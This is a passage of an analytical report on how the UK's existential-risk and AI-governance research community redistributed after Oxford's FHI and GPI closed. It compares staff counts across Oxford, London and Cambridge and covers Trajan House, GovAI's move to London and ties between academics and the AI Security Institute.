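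GovAI hopes its new office will serve as "a central node in the field of AI governance". In November 2025, speakers at an event there on the two years since the first AI Safety Summit included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, along with Leung and staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. FHI attracted distinguished visitors to Oxford too, but GovAI's move made it easier for ministers to attend, since a talk at King's Cross takes less time out of their day.

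Forethought's founders set up in Oxford in mid-2024, although no university department required them to be there. The other new bodies are weak evidence for or against a shift to London. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the university, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative has no known office, and the government was always likely to put its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems, in London. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was publishing reports by 2021, so it cannot have been a reaction to either closure.

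That leaves one organisation for each city, far too few to show a general preference. The two also do different work. GovAI mainly wants to advise governments and companies, while Forethought writes long reports on questions few officials are asking yet, which it can do from a quieter city.

### Trajan House since the institutes left

The history of Trajan House shows what Oxford lost more clearly than the choices of new organisations do. The university leased about half of the building for FHI and GPI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism leased the rest, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*. The university expected the two institutes to expand into the extra space, but FHI was under a hiring freeze by the time it moved in.

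*Trajan House current goals and updates*, written by the building's manager in 2026, names four former tenants. FHI and GPI had closed, and GovAI was in London. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had also left the building but has kept a tie to the university. In May 2026 the Oxford Martin School still listed some Our World in Data staff.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has run the building since August 2025, the month after GPI closed. The Centre and Forethought are the main tenants, and people from several other organisations have desks there, including 80,000 Hours, Longview and the Future of Life Institute. The manager was looking for three to five more organisations, each with three to 20 or more people.

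The manager argues that Oxford still has the conditions that produced the study of existential risk: "academic density, intellectual freedom, and focus over pace". The university is as dense with academics as ever, but the institutes that brought some of them to Trajan House have closed. The building is now a base for a movement, one research group and some individual researchers.

Effective altruism has also given up a second property, with no gain to London. Effective Ventures, the charity that first ran Trajan House, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, in April 2022 with £17 million from Open Philanthropy. The charity decided to sell after hearing from the Abbey's major donors and promised the proceeds to other charities, according to the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*. It later sold the house for under £6 million, as reported in Civil Society's *Historic manor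 house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), and is now winding down.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder, also continued to support Oxford after FHI's troubles began. It recommended a grant of £244,000 for an office there (*Effective Ventures Foundation office space 2023*) and lists a similar grant of $500,000 for 2024. Neither grant page names the office, but it was probably Trajan House.

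### Headcounts in three cities

No known survey counts the field's researchers by British city, so the best substitute is to count staff at the main organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience listed 11 people in May 2024. In Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 people in May 2026. That institute includes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and many of its members work on subjects other than existential risk.

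| City | Organisation | Around 2020 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | FHI | about 40 staff | closed |
| Oxford | GPI | 16 researchers (2022) | closed |
| Oxford | Forethought | did not exist | 14 staff (2026) |
| Oxford | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | did not exist | about 9 staff (2026) |
| London | GovAI | part of FHI | 40 staff (2025) |
| London | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | not known | 11 staff (2024) |
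| London | AI Security Institute | did not exist | not known |
| Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | not known | 53 people (2026) |

On these figures, Oxford fell from about 56 people to about 23, while London reached about 51 even without AISI. The comparison is rough because the GPI figure covers only researchers, the Oxford Martin figure excludes 14 doctoral students, and some of GovAI's 40 staff work in Washington. Oxford's decline is still too large for these differences in counting to explain.

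London's lead depends heavily on GovAI. If GovAI had stayed in Oxford, Oxford would have 63 people and London would have 11 plus AISI's staff. Oxford's total would be higher than at FHI's peak, despite both closures. AISI might still have put London ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

The closures also look small compared with the growth of the whole field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide in 2022, 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 the total was 1,100, including 600 technical researchers. The analysis lists ten technical researchers at FHI, fewer than the 15 in a single research group at Cambridge. Those ten were about 3 per cent of the technical field in 2022 and would have been under 2 per cent in 2025, even if FHI had kept them all.

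Job adverts are a weaker indicator, because nobody seems to have counted them by city, but they do show that Oxford is still recruiting. Forethought and the Oxford Martin group advertised posts in 2026, as did Cambridge for its work on digital minds. GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25 to 50 per cent that year and has prepared for up to 30 more staff in the coming years. London's lead will probably grow if GovAI carries out those plans.

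### Oxford academics at the AI Security Institute

Some Oxford academics have worked for AISI while keeping their university posts. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director of AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, has been a research director at AISI. Neither came from FHI or GPI, so their work for AISI is not evidence that the closures pushed people towards London.

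Henry de Zoete has links to both Oxford and London but is not a career academic. He used to advise the prime minister on AI, and in April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed him as a senior adviser and visiting fellow. By November he was a director of AISI, and in that role he co-wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It is unclear whether he kept the fellowship.

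Leung is the most prominent person from FHI at AISI. She had been AISI's chief technology officer, and the government made her vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She has no known current post at Oxford.

AISI has given London more weight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than private companies. They also note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Governments were reacting to rapid progress in AI, and Britain would have wanted such an institute even if FHI and GPI had stayed open. AISI in fact began in November 2023, five months before FHI closed.

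### California, or out of the university

Only two of the 38 people are known to be in the Bay Area, although California is a plausible rival to London because the leading AI companies are there and Forethought offers its researchers desks in Berkeley. Those two, Jan Leike and Katja Grace, left FHI long before it closed. Philip Trammell moved to Stanford before GPI closed. Two early GovAI staff members left for Anthropic after GovAI had already become independent.

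Six of the 38 have their latest known job in the United States, one more than in London. They are Leike, Grace, the former FHI scholar Ashwin Acharya, who went to Washington, and the philosophers Jacob Barrett, David Thorstad and Elliott Thornley. Christian Tarsney worked in Texas for three years but is now in Toronto. Of the six, only Thornley was still at his institute when it was closing, and the philosophers' moves mostly reflect the ordinary academic job market.

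The change is better described as a move out of the university than as a move to any particular city. GovAI, Forethought and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative together have about 56 people, roughly as many as FHI and GPI had at their largest. In 2020 most of this research took place inside the Faculty of Philosophy. By 2026 the three largest groups that had grown out of it were independent nonprofits, two of which had raised money and hired staff without seeking a university's approval.

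This is a change more in who employs people to do the work than in where former staff ended up. Of the 38 former staff, 18 are at universities and 14 at independent organisations. Thirteen of the 18 are at universities other than Oxford. Most people now at GovAI and Forethought never worked at FHI or GPI, so the independent groups replaced the institutes' jobs without rehiring most of their researchers.

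### One labour market?

Perhaps it makes little sense to count Oxford and London separately, since they are about an hour apart by train. Someone who lives in Oxford can take a job in London without moving. Forethought asks researchers who live in London to come to Oxford on Tuesdays. Trajan House's manager mentioned the good links to London and invited people to spend time in Oxford in June 2026 after an effective altruism conference in London. AISI's part-time academics also need the two cities to be close.

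On this view, GovAI's move is more like a move within one market than a loss for Oxford. Its staff can still see former colleagues, and Garfinkel is still on the Oxford Martin group's list. Three of the seven speakers at GovAI's November 2025 event had ties to Oxford. Leung had worked at FHI, and de Zoete and Anthropic's Nitarshan Rajkumar were on the Oxford Martin list in April 2026. If Oxford is in the same market as London, so is Cambridge, which has direct trains from King's Cross.

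GovAI evidently thought the difference between Oxford and London mattered, since it accepted the cost and disruption of moving. Distance also matters more for some work than for other work. A policy researcher who needs to meet an official once a fortnight can manage from either city. But the conversations that kept Sandberg from reaching his office depended on people being in the same corridor every day, and a weekly train journey replaces only some of them.

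Oxford and London are probably close to a single job market, though they are still too far apart for a research group that wants to meet in person every day. The best test would be what GovAI's Oxford staff did in April 2025. If most of them kept both their homes and their jobs, the two cities do share a job market. GovAI has not published how many moved, how many commute and how many left.
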